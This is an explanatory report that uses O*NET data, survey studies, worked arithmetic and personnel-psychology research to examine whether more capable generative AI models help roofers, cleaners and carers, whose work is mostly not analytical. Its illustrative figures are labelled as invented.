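# Does a more intelligent tool help people whose work is not analytical?

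## What the question asks and how usefulness is measured

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that answer questions and produce text, computer code or images on request. Their makers release stronger versions every few months. "Stronger" mostly means more capable, or able to do a range of harder cognitive tasks correctly. Tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming and similar skills measure this capability. Usefulness is what the tool changes for its user, whether in time saved, output, earnings or some other result the user values, and it does not necessarily increase with capability.

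When a company replaces the model behind its AI app with a better one, a programmer and a roofer who both use the app get the same improvement. The programmer has the app open all day, and because most of his work is reading, writing and correcting code, better code from the app affects almost everything he does. The roofer spends her day laying felt, cutting shingles and moving scaffolding, and in the evening she may use the app to price a job or write a letter to a customer. It is not obvious how much of the improvement she can use, and the same is true for people who drive, clean, cook, repair, farm or look after others.

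### Work that is mostly not analysis

Non-analytical work consists mainly of physical, caring or face-to-face tasks. A job belongs in this class because of the share of working time each kind of task takes, regardless of the worker's ability or how much judgement the job needs. For example, the *Roofers* page on My Next Move, a US careers site, lists balance, a strong back and a steady hand, but also spotting problems and weighing the pros and cons of different solutions. Roofers think all day, mostly about the surface in front of them and while their hands are full. Little of that thinking takes the form of text or figures they could type into an app.

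Researchers who want to describe the mix of tasks in a job precisely usually start from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, which are short descriptions of things people do in a particular job. Its compilers group the statements into over 2,000 "detailed work activities", then group those into 325 broader activities, and finally into 41 very general ones, such as analysing data or operating vehicles. Researchers can use these groups to compare jobs that seem to have little in common.

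The entries also show that most jobs mix analytical and non-analytical work. A search for roofers in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* brings up 23 tasks. Twenty-one are plainly physical, from pouring hot asphalt to clearing snow. The other two are inspecting problem roofs to choose the best repair and estimating the materials and labour for a job. The tasks on O*NET's *Computer Programmers* page are mostly writing, testing and documenting code, but they also include training subordinates, coordinating their work and consulting managers about what a program is for. Two-thirds of the programmers who answered O*NET's questions reported constant contact with other people. So "non-analytical" describes one end of a range, and a job's place on that range depends on how much time goes to each kind of work.

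The O*NET database does not record the share of the week that each task takes. Its *Task Ratings* file covers each task's importance, relevance and frequency. Some entries are also old. The task statements for roofers' helpers date from 2008, according to My Next Move's *Data sources for Helpers--Roofers*.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the gap by asking workers directly. Respondents to its national US survey see the ten O*NET activities that matter most in their occupation, then report which ones they do and, of those, which generative AI regularly helps with. The answers record whether a person does a task but not for how long. That weakness matters more for roofers than for programmers. A roofer who ticks five activities, one of them estimating, appears to spend a fifth of her time on estimates, when she might spend two hours a week.

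### Having the tool, improving the tool, keeping the gain

"Does AI help the roofer?" can ask whether she is better off with an AI tool than without one, or whether the next model will leave her better off than the present one does. Even where there is a gain, someone other than the roofer may receive it.

A tool's total value is the benefit of having it at all, and its marginal value is the extra benefit from the next improvement. A tool can have either one without the other. Suppose the roofer uses the app only to turn her notes into a written quotation, and the current model already does this without mistakes. The tool is useful to her every week, but a model that does better on mathematics tests would add nothing. Now suppose she wants the app to judge storm damage from photographs, and the current model gets this wrong too often for her to rely on it. The tool has no value for that purpose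 today, and an improvement that made it reliable would be worth a great deal.

Much of the evidence on what AI is worth measures only its total value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user in March 2026 would want $124.50. The median was only about $11, meaning half of users would accept that much or less, and a minority who value the tools very highly raise the average.

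Neither figure measures the value of a better model, because a person can put a high price on having a chatbot and still place little value on having the best one. The average had risen from $98 the previous July, but people had those eight months to find new uses, so the rise combines the effects of better models and more practice. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found no detectable difference among the valuations of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users.

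Who keeps the gain depends as much on the roofer's contract as on the software. If she works for herself and prices by the job, she can use an hour saved on paperwork for another job or for rest. If a firm pays her by the hour, the saved hour goes to the firm. If every roofing firm in town saves the same hour and they compete on price, some of the benefit goes to their customers.

Surveys of what workers do with saved time have produced conflicting results. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and asked those who used AI how it had changed the time their tasks took and the amount they produced. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero, and they conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. They may be right, but poor recall of both quantities would also produce a correlation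 near zero. More than a third of users reported that their output had fallen, which makes the output answers look unreliable. Futurism reported that in a study the economist Anders Humlum co-wrote, more than 80 percent of workers used the saved time for more work and fewer than 10 percent took it as time off.

### The accounting

Bick and his co-authors give a simple formula that keeps these matters in order. Count the output of each task before AI as 1. Of the workers who do task $t$, a share $a_t$ adopts AI for it, and AI raises the output of those workers on that task by a proportion $g_t$. Average output on the task becomes $1 + a_t g_t$. Weight each task by its share of all work, $\omega_t$, add up, and subtract the starting point:

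$$\text{productivity gain} = \sum_t \omega_t \, a_t \, g_t$$

The total gain is the sum, over all tasks, of each task's share times its adoption rate times the gain when the tool is used. Bick and colleagues write this formula for a whole economy, but it works equally well for one occupation if the task shares are that occupation's own.

An example with invented numbers shows this for the two trades. Suppose programmers spend 70% of their time on tasks that AI can speed up, 80% of them use it for those tasks, and those who do get 50% more done in the same time. (The 80% is close to the 81% of programmers in the survey by Bick and his co-authors who use generative AI somewhere in their job.) Roofers spend 10% of their time on such tasks, 30% of them use AI for those tasks, and those who do also get 50% more done. AI doesn't help either group with their remaining tasks. Now suppose a better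 model doubles the gain per use.

| Invented numbers | Programmers | Roofers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 28% | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 1.5% |
| Gain per use doubles, same users | 0.70 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 56% | 0.10 × 0.30 × 1.00 = 3% |
| Gain per use doubles and more people use AI | 0.70 × 0.90 × 1.00 = 63% | 0.10 × 0.60 × 1.00 = 6% |

If the same people use it, the better model doubles the gain in both trades, adding another 28 points for programmers and another 1.5 for roofers. The programmers' gain is nearly nineteen times the roofers' both before and after the improvement. That ratio combines a factor of seven from the task share and a factor of about 2.7 from adoption. A better model might reduce the adoption factor by bringing in more roofers, but it can't reduce the task-share factor unless it starts to help with the physical tasks or roofers come to spend their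 time differently.

These figures are averages over many people. An adoption rate of 30% means that 30% of roofers use the tool. In the first row, a roofer who uses it gains 5% and one who doesn't gains nothing.

Bick and his co-authors add an adoption rule to explain why more people would start using the tool, as in the last row of the table. A worker uses AI for a task only if the gain exceeds that worker's own cost of using it. In symbols, worker $i$ adopts for task $t$ when $g_t > \chi_{i,t}$, where $\chi_{i,t}$ is the cost. This cost includes much more than the subscription fee. They split it into a part that belongs to the task (such as confidential records that nobody may paste into a chatbot), a part that belongs to the worker (skills, beliefs, past experience with AI) and a remainder specific to that worker on that task. For a roofer, one could add the difficulty of taking out and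 using a phone on a ladder while wearing tar-covered gloves.

Costs differ from person to person, so at any given gain the tool is worth using for some workers and not for others. If $F_t(g)$ is the share of workers whose cost is below $g$, then adoption is $a_t = F_t(g_t)$, and task $t$ contributes $\omega_t \, g_t \, F_t(g_t)$ to the total. Greater capability can raise this contribution by giving existing users more from each use and by making the tool worthwhile for some people who had not used it. In the table, the step from the first row to the second shows only the first effect, and the last row adds the second. With both effects, the roofers' gain quadruples from 1.5% to 6%, while the programmers' gain grows to 2.25 times its original size. The roofers' gain therefore grows more in proportion but much less in percentage points, 4.5 against 35. Disagreements about whether better AI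 "closes the gap" sometimes arise only because people use different measures of it.

In the second route, if a small improvement is enough to make someone start using the tool, the rule implies that the gain barely outweighs the trouble of using it. Their output rises by the full gain, but they end up only slightly better off. A large improvement can benefit new users more. A roofer for whom the effort of using the tool offsets a 70% gain won't use it when it offers 50%, but will when it offers 100%, and then comes out ahead by the equivalent of a 30% gain. US data from 2026 are consistent with this but don't prove it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the total value of AI tools to US users at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Between March and July 2026, new users accounted for the growth while the value per user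 fell slightly, as expected if the new users had less to gain.

Who keeps the gain also matters under this rule, because a worker weighs what she herself gains from a tool against what she gives up to use it. If the firm keeps the benefit of the hour an app saves, a roofer on an hourly wage has little reason to learn it, even where the estimated gain is large. Clerical workers use AI less than predictions based on their tasks would suggest, and Bick and his co-authors suspect that weak incentives of this kind are one of the causes.

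The formula overstates the tool's usefulness because it treats extra output on any task as valuable by itself. Writing twice as many estimates doesn't mean the roofer will install twice as many roofs. If she has a fixed four hours of office work in a forty-hour week, a 50% gain gets it done in two hours and forty minutes, which saves her an hour and twenty minutes. Doubling the gain to 100% saves another forty minutes. However capable the model is, speeding up her office work can't save her more than four hours.

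Three views of the roofer's prospects focus on different terms in the formula. The first is that thinking isn't what limits manual and caring work, so the task share is small and will stay small however much the models improve. The second is that adoption will rise with capability, because a more capable tool is worth the trouble for more people. The third is that the gains go to users who bring skills of their own, which economists call skill complementarity. If so, $g_t$ varies from one user to the next, although the formula treats it as a single number for each task.

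### Four ways to measure usefulness

**Reported hours saved** are the easiest evidence to collect, but people's estimates can be very inaccurate, and they don't measure the worth of the work done faster. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. AI had slowed them down. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more valuable their work had become). The median answer was a threefold change for speed, but a change of between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people start doing things because AI makes them quick. A researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that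 would have taken days without AI. This counts as days saved on the speed measure, even if the project hardly needed the dashboard.

Measuring output avoids relying on workers' memories. Researchers give some workers the tool, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups produce. These trials don't show whether people would have used the tool, or used it well, on their own. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that experimenters often tell participants to use the tool and train them in it first, which removes most of the cost in the adoption rule. Recruitment has recently become a problem too. When METR (2026) began a new experiment with developers in August 2025, so many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI that METR now considers the result unreliable and probably too low. Output is also hard to count in the jobs this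 report is concerned with. A care worker who spends longer with each patient may be counted as producing less, but may well be doing the job better.

Many workers care most about their earnings, and earnings data come from records instead of memory. But earnings don't capture gains that go to the employer or the customer, gains the worker takes as an easier day, or any gains in unpaid work. They also change for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a hailstorm that increases demand for roofers.

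Willingness to pay, or the payment people would accept to go without a tool, can in principle reflect everything a user cares about, including convenience and pleasure, but it misses benefits the user doesn't personally receive. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that as weak evidence, partly because its salary figures were estimates and the answers varied surprisingly widely, and partly because the value of what the tools produce at work goes mainly to the employer. The answers are also hypothetical and depend on how much money a person has. A roofer on an hourly wage might offer almost nothing for an app that saves her firm several hours a week.

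## The case that thinking is not what limits this work

People who doubt that smarter tools will help the roofer point out that only four of her forty hours go on office work. They accept that the tools are intelligent and that roofers think, but they doubt that more or better thinking would get many more roofs finished. If they are right, an AI tool may still be worth having, but later models will add little to what early ones provide.

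### The ceiling on saved time

Suppose every finished roof needs both information work (pricing, ordering, invoices, letters) and physical work, in fixed proportions. Let $s$ be the share of the roofer's time that information work takes before she has a tool, and let the tool make that work $k$ times as fast. A job that used to take one unit of time then takes $(1-s)+s/k$. If she fills the time she saves with more jobs of the same kind, her output rises by

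$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}-1$$

As the tool gets faster, $s/k$ approaches zero and the gain approaches $1/(1-s)-1$. With $s=0.10$, that limit is $1/0.90-1$, or about 11%. A tool that finished her paperwork instantly would reach the limit, and a more intelligent one couldn't exceed it by doing the same paperwork. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if some of its work can't be divided among them. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu have applied similar reasoning to a whole economy.

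The table compares her with a programmer who spends 70% of his time on work that the tool speeds up. It uses the same invented shares of time as before, but here everyone uses the tool.

| Speed of information work | Roofer's gain in output (10% of time) | Programmer's gain in output (70% of time) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 5.3% | 54% |
| Four times as fast | 8.1% | 111% |
| Eight times as fast | 9.6% | 158% |
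| Instant | 11.1% | 233% |

A tool that doubles the roofer's speed at office work, a modest standard for drafting letters, gives her nearly half the gain that any tool could. All later models together can add at most 5.8 percentage points to her output. Going from four times to eight times as fast would save her another half hour of her four hours of office work. The same step adds almost 48 points to the programmer's output.

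If a tool speeds up information work by a further 1%, output rises by about 1% multiplied by the share of time that information work still takes. That share starts at 10% for the roofer, so she gets 0.1% more done. It falls to 5.3% once the tool has doubled her speed at information work, and to 1.4% at eight times the original speed. Each improvement leaves less time for the next one to save, so the marginal value of a better tool can fall to almost nothing while the tool keeps the total value it already had.

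Doubling her speed would make her 10% more productive by the formula that Bick and his co-authors use, because the formula counts the extra quotations as output. If only finished roofs count, she gains 5.3%.

The limit is not low in every job that this report would class as non-analytical. A cleaner who spends 2% of her time on messages and timesheets has a ceiling of 2%. A home-care worker who spends a quarter of each shift on records and scheduling has one of 33%, and for her a fast and reliable way to write notes could matter a good deal. (These shares are invented too.)

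Even 11% may be too high for the roofer. If she does her paperwork at nine in the evening, she can't spend the hour she saves on a roof. She gets an hour's rest, which she may value more than another roof, but it doesn't add to her output. She may also be waiting for customers, dry weather or a permit. The permit is an institutional bottleneck, and the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks of that kind, such as governance, for AI's small effect on the economy so far.

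In another respect, 11% is too low. It counts only the time a tool can save on thinking, but a ten-minute decision can determine how the roofer spends the next three days. Suppose that, besides her office work, she loses 5% of her time to redoing repairs because she misjudged where the water was getting in. A tool that made her paperwork instant and every diagnosis correct would free 15% of her time and raise the ceiling to $1/0.85-1$, or almost 18%. So besides the arithmetic, defenders of the case have to show that people in these jobs already decide about as well as anyone could.

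### Decisions with little room for improvement

The economist Noah Smith uses Terence Tao, whom he considers the greatest living mathematician, as an example on his blog Noahpinion. Smith writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" when discussing where to get lunch. Smith expects AI to overtake Tao at mathematics, but says it may never choose lunch much better than a thoughtful person does, because it may not be possible to choose much better.

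Suppose an office worker has five places to eat within walking distance and would rate them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8 out of ten. Picking at random gets her 6.8 on average. After a few weeks she knows them all and always gets an 8. An infinitely intelligent adviser couldn't get her a better lunch, because that would take a new restaurant, which more thought can't provide.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, makes a more general version of this argument. In tweets that Smith quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than something like height that can always increase. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work barely shows once the ball is nearly a sphere. In his 2019 definition, which the blog pgpbpadilla reproduces, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into skills, given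 what it already knew and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. This efficiency plausibly has a maximum, since a learner can't extract more from its experience than the experience contains.

Chollet says that clever people still fall somewhat short of the bound, and that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages by using external tools.

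All this is conjecture, because nobody has measured how close intelligence is to its limit. Chollet also uses "intelligence" to mean how efficiently a system learns, whereas a roofer using an app would mostly rely on what it has already learned. A tool can keep accumulating knowledge of roofing materials and building rules long after its learning efficiency has stopped improving.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are few real tasks where human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they argue, trained people already predict outcomes about as well as possible, and the remaining "irreducible error" comes from randomness. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections, especially if the humans work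 in teams and have simple automated tools.

Statisticians write the idea like this. Let $y$ be what a roofing job will really cost, $x$ everything the roofer can see when she prices it, $f(x)$ the best estimate anyone could make from $x$, and $\hat{y}$ her own estimate. Then

$$E[(y-\hat{y})^2] = \sigma^2 + E[(\hat{y}-f(x))^2]$$

The left side is her average squared error. The term $\sigma^2$ comes from things nobody can infer from $x$, such as rotten boards under shingles that look sound, and the last term comes from her own misjudgement. A more intelligent estimator can reduce only the last term.

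In an invented example, hidden damage and other surprises make the costs of roofing jobs vary by $600 (one standard deviation) around the best possible estimate, and an experienced roofer's own misjudgement adds a typical error of $300. Her overall typical error is $\sqrt{600^2+300^2}$, or $671. A flawless adviser would reduce it to $600, an improvement of about a tenth. A beginner whose own error is $900 has an overall typical error of $1,082, and the same adviser would cut that by 45%. Narayanan and Kapoor write specifically about trained humans, and the argument is much weaker for anybody else.

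"Irreducible" also means irreducible given $x$. If the roofer lifts a few shingles or buys a moisture meter, $x$ contains more information and $\sigma^2$ falls. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, says of AI in general that better reasoning fills the space between known facts faster but doesn't produce new facts. Even good measurements are of limited help in a chaotic system, where a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in predicting the future. A roofer who has stripped a roof on Monday wants to know whether it will rain on Thursday of the following week, but how far ahead she can know depends on the atmosphere as well as on her weather app.

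Sosin says AI does very well at coding, mathematics and most administrative work because the space between facts is well behaved there. For the roofer, this is the office work, the part of her job with an 11% ceiling.

In a working day, the lunch example fits the decisions people make constantly and get quick feedback on, such as where to put the ladder, what order to clean the rooms in, or how to persuade a particular old man to drink his tea. The worker has tried the options and knows things about the place or the person that nobody has written down. The example fits poorly when an answer exists but the worker doesn't have it. A carer may know how to coax her patient and have no idea whether his new tablets are safe with his old ones. A roofer may never have laid the membrane that the architect has specified. In such cases $\sigma^2$ is small and the worker's own error is large, which is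 the reverse of what the argument requires. These questions come up less often than where to put the ladder, but mistakes on them can be serious. None of these writers counts how many decisions in manual or caring work are of each type.

Smith still gives several reasons to expect large gains from AI even if its intelligence tops out near the human level, and one of them applies directly to manual work. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors that hardly anyone can match, because its employees use countless small techniques that no single person could explain. Smith imagines a factory with sensors all over the plant, where workers wear recording glasses and gloves. AI would combine the data, suggest small changes to the process, track which ones work and repeat the cycle. A roofing firm could in principle do something similar, which would help with the other 90% of the roofer's time. Smith has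 no trial to support this, and he says the method depends on processing a lot of data very quickly, not on raw intelligence. If it works, that would be evidence that AI can do a lot for manual workers, but not that they need more intelligent models.

### What ability is worth in simple and complex jobs

Some indirect evidence comes from studies of people rather than software. For about a century, psychologists have tested workers' general mental ability, which includes reasoning with words, numbers and shapes, and checked whether high scorers do their jobs better. If thinking isn't what limits simple manual work, the scores should predict performance less well there than in complex work.

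John Hunter's classic analysis for the US Department of Labor, which he and Ronda Hunter published in 1984, covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gives its results by type of job. The correlation between test scores and job performance (the test's validity) was .58 in professional and managerial jobs, .51 in jobs of medium complexity, .40 in semi-skilled jobs and .23 in completely unskilled ones.

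A correlation between intelligence and output doesn't tell an employer how much more the abler worker produces, because that also depends on how much output varies between workers. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) measured this variation in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*. One standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. These figures exclude sales jobs, where the variation was larger.

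Multiplying the correlation by the spread gives the extra output to expect from a worker whose ability is one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of people's). Schmidt and Hunter calculate what a better hiring test is worth to a firm by multiplying that product by the average test score of the people hired.

| Type of job | Correlation | Spread of output | Gain from one standard deviation of ability | If the medium-job correlation is .31 | If it is .22 |
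|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | .23 | 19% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Semi-skilled | .40 | 19% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| Skilled, medium complexity | .51 | 32% | 16% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Professional and managerial | .58 | 48% | 28% | 17% | 12% |

On the classic figures, the same advantage in ability is worth about six times as much in a professional job as in an unskilled one. That is strong support for the sceptics as far as unskilled work goes. (The last two columns use lower, more recent estimates and assume that every correlation in the table shrinks in the same proportion.)

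It supports the case less well in the skilled trades. The researchers graded the complexity of jobs mainly by what they require people to do with data, and in some cases with things, so a physical job can rank well above the bottom. Schmidt and Hunter place 62% of all American jobs in the medium group. A labourer who carries bundles of shingles up a ladder presumably belongs in the first row of the table, but a roofer who traces leaks and plans the job is doing skilled work, for which the classic estimate is 16%. That is more than the 11% she could gain if her paperwork vanished. If the estimate is anywhere near right, ability must help with the roofing itself as well as the paperwork.

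Researchers dispute whether it is near right, partly because of a statistical correction. Employers tend to turn away weaker candidates, so the people in a job differ less in ability than the applicants did, and the correlation between ability and performance among them comes out too low. Researchers therefore scale it up. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues objected that their predecessors had taken the size of this correction from studies of job applicants and applied it to studies of existing staff, most of whom had never had to pass the test. Without the excess correction, they arrived at .31 instead of .51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16 before corrections and .22 after them.

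Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, replies that people sort themselves into jobs that suit their ability, and that interviews and school qualifications select for it indirectly, so the range of ability among existing staff is narrow even when nobody has tested them. He also objects that the .51 applied to jobs of medium complexity, while the .31 mixes all levels. This second objection is fair, and it also affects the last two columns of the table above.

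In the old data, general mental ability still predicts performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to 467 technical reports on the test battery that Hunter had analysed. Their correlations were lower than his but in the same order: .50 for high-complexity jobs, .44 for medium and .32 for low. However, they used corrections of the kind that Sackett disputes, and the most complex jobs got the largest upward adjustment because they had the narrowest range of ability. That could explain some of the difference between simple and complex jobs. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, maintain that in newer studies the correlations are small and much the same at every level of complexity.

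If they are right and the correlation is .22 everywhere, the gain from one standard deviation of ability is 4.2% in low-complexity jobs, 7.0% in medium and 10.6% in high, because workers in complex jobs still differ more in what they produce. The gradient is much flatter (2.5 to 1 instead of 6 to 1) but doesn't disappear. It would disappear only if the estimates of how much workers differ in output (19%, 32% and 48%) were also wrong. They could be, since Hunter and colleagues corrected those figures for restricted range too. The gradient in output probably survives, but its steepness is unknown.

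The answer also depends on how researchers judge performance. They mostly ask supervisors, and Richardson and Norgate cite studies in which workers' height and looks influenced the ratings. In one study of salespeople, ability had a correlation of .40 with supervisors' ratings but .04 with actual sales. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites an army project that found the reverse pattern among US soldiers. Ability had a correlation of only .15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but .65 with general soldiering proficiency. Since soldiering is mostly not desk work, the .65 correlation counts against the view that reasoning ability makes no difference to practical jobs.

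Production records count what people produce in ordinary work, so they are the closest measure of usefulness in the sense of output. Salgado and Moscoso found that ability correlated with production records at .39 in jobs of medium complexity and .21 in jobs of low complexity. The correlations were much higher, at .57 and .41, for work sample tests, in which people perform part of the job under observation, though the .41 comes from only two studies. Ability seems to affect what people can do more than what they get done in a normal week. This favours the sceptics, and is roughly what we would expect if effort, materials and the pace of the crew also limit output.

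### From abler workers to better tools

Even if research settled how much a worker's own ability matters, it would probably overstate what a tool can do, because a tool helps only when she uses it. The roofer uses her own ability in all forty hours of her week, including when her hands are full. It lets her notice that a piece of flashing looks wrong before she thinks to ask about it. An app can work only with what she shows it or types in. If the 16% gain from ability were spread evenly over her week, and she had the app open for a tenth of it, a tool that raised her thinking by one standard deviation during that time would increase her output by 1.6%, or by 0.7% on the lowest estimate in the table. The true figure could be higher, because she can choose to ask about the decisions with the most at stake.

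A worker can also ignore the tool, which she can't do with her own judgement. She may distrust it after one bad answer, or her foreman may want things done his way. Even the advice she follows may be bad, and how reliable the tool must be before she should rely on it is a separate question from how intelligent it is.

Studies of workers may, however, understate the benefit of having a tool. In Kulikowski's account, able people do better work largely because they learn more about the job, and learn it faster. Ability takes months or years to improve a worker's performance in this way, while a tool has the knowledge from the start. An app that can explain how to seal an unfamiliar membrane might help a first-year roofer far more than a standard deviation of ability, which would only have helped her learn the same thing eventually.

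They don't necessarily understate the benefit of improving the model. If the present model already gives her the correct instructions for the membrane, one that reasons better will give her the same ones. A better model helps her more only where the present one lacks the answer, or has the relevant facts but can't combine them. Tracing a leak from a dozen photographs might be such a case.

A standard deviation of human ability is also not a natural unit for progress in AI. The studies compare people within the ordinary range of the workforce, so they can't show how much an adviser far outside that range would help any of them. Sceptics can cite the lunch example to argue that such an adviser would help little more than one within the range. They may be right, but their argument then depends again on the conjecture about diminishing returns rather than on the data about workers.

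### When the mix of tasks changes

Critics of the bottleneck argument reply that the roofer's job, which it has treated as fixed, may change. If thinking becomes easier to get, people may find new uses for it. The roofer spends a tenth of her time thinking, which limits how much a smarter tool can help her, but that share reflects how firms organise roofing today.

At first, though, a better tool makes her job more physical. Once it has doubled the speed of her office work, that work takes 5.3% of her time instead of 10%. Office work will take up a larger share of her week only if the amount she wants to do grows by more than the tool speeds it up. If the tool is four times as fast, four hours of office work shrink to one, and she would have to do more than four times as much to spend longer on it than she used to.

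She might give every customer an illustrated report on their roof, prepare their insurance claims, or offer yearly inspections, none of which was worth doing when each one took an evening. She would then be selling a somewhat different product. The ceiling applies only to selling more of the same one, so it doesn't include the value of the reports.

Firms can also divide the work differently. One person with a good tool might do the pricing for five crews, leaving the roofer with no office work. Her employer would get four more hours of roofing a week from her, but roofing is harder on her knees. Or the firm might send a less experienced worker to inspect roofs with the help of an app, freeing her for difficult repairs. In both cases the gain comes from reorganising the crew, and she may not share in it.

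In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan makes points that support both sides. He notes that radiologists still have jobs, apparently not because they do anything better than AI. "Maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks," he suggests. If he is right, we can't predict a job's future by adding up the tasks a tool can do, and the arithmetic of $s$ and $k$ is too simple. He predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping control of it, and notes that the industrial revolution also redefined work almost completely. But he adds that although the internet now mediates most knowledge work, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning, its effects on productivity were small and took a few decades to unfold.

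The industrial revolution redefined manual work with machines that spun, lifted and hauled. A model that only reasons better can change who prices the job, who inspects the roof and what the customer buys, but somebody still has to carry the shingles up. If enough homeowners paid for reports and inspections to fill three-tenths of the roofer's week, the ceiling on her gain would be 43% instead of 11%, and later models could help with much more of her work.

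## The case that a more capable tool becomes useful to more people

The limit on how much a roofer can gain from a tool matters only if she uses one. In the invented example that compared the two trades, seven roofers in ten didn't. A better model might lead some of them to start using one, even if it did little for the three who already did. Under the adoption rule that Bick and his co-authors use, it could do this either by increasing the gain from each use or by making the tool less trouble to use.

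### Less work for the user

Suppose good advice about a leak saves a roofer ten minutes, but she needs eight minutes to type a description the model can use and four to check the answer. She would lose two minutes by asking, so she doesn't. If a better model can give the same advice from a photograph and a spoken sentence, and the whole exchange takes four minutes, she saves six minutes.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes some tools of this kind. Electricians send pictures of faulty equipment to the Electrician's Assistant, from Schneider Electric. A language model compares the pictures with a large database of machines and past faults, then suggests what to try next. An assistant for cleaners can recommend a product and technique for a stubborn grease stain, with a video, and uses computer vision to check the finished job.

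On a Chinese delivery platform, riders with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews because the job involves phoning customers. In 2024 the platform's developers added a chatbot that turns the rider's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these riders went on to outperform their hearing colleagues.

All this is evidence that having a tool is valuable, but none of it compares a better model with a worse one. The riders also needed accurate speech recognition much more than reasoning. Once the chatbot could understand a customer's directions to the right door, a model that scored higher on mathematics tests would hardly have helped them more.

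In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) suspects that they already are for many uses. He doubts that a model needs to settle famous mathematical conjectures before it can give someone a taco recipe. Where models already help a lot, he asks what more capability offers "other than the ability to be lazy", since a careful user could often get the same result by setting up a weaker model properly. But a roofer with her hands full can't do that setup, so she may not use the tool at all unless a more capable model makes it unnecessary.

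### When unreliable advice starts to pay

Suppose a piece of repair advice saves the roofer 30 minutes when it is right and costs her 180 when it is wrong, because she has to undo the repair and start again. She can't tell which it is until afterwards. If the advice is right with probability $p$, following it saves her on average

$$30p - 180(1-p) = 210p - 180$$

minutes. This is positive only when $p$ is above 180/210, or about 86%. At 70% accuracy she would lose 33 minutes per use, and at 80% she would lose 12. She leaves the app alone in both cases, so the improvement from 70% to 80% is worth nothing to her. At 95% the app saves her 19.5 minutes per use. A perfect one would save 30, so from there all further progress is worth at most another 10.5.

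If right advice saves $G$ minutes and wrong advice wastes $L$ minutes, the tool is worth using when its accuracy exceeds $L/(G+L)$. A good draft of a letter may save a roofer 30 minutes and a bad one may waste five, so the tool is worth using for drafting at any accuracy above 14%. Wrong advice about a membrane might waste two eight-hour days, which raises the threshold to 97% if right advice still saves 30 minutes. As models improve, they become worth using for one task after another, starting with those where mistakes waste little time. Each roofer's benefit may stay flat for long periods and then jump, while the total benefit across thousands of roofers rises smoothly.

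In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans doubted that such improvements help. He accepted that better models produce better pictures, and that people can spot and fix the mistakes in a draft email. But other questions have only right and wrong answers. He asked ChatGPT how many lift operators worked in the United States in 1980. It gave him wrong numbers instead of the correct 21,982, even after he supplied the census document and said where to look. A better model might be more likely to get it right, but Evans did not find "an answer that's perhaps more likely to be right" useful if he couldn't tell whether it was.

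Evans's argument holds below the threshold. Above it, advice is worth having even though the roofer can't tell good from bad, because over many jobs it saves more time than it wastes. Evans partly concedes this when he says that models might come to be right 99.99% of the time. At that accuracy, advice that saves 30 minutes would be worth taking unless the average mistake wasted about 5,000 hours or more. His test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that later ones have far surpassed, but his distinction between mistakes people can see and mistakes they can't still matters.

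If a second roofer can check the same advice in ten minutes and always catches a mistake, she loses only those ten minutes when the advice is wrong.

| Accuracy of advice | Minutes saved per use by a roofer who can't check | Minutes saved by one who always checks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 (she doesn't use it) | 11 |
| 80% | 0 (she doesn't use it) | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 |
| 95% | 19.5 | 18.5 |
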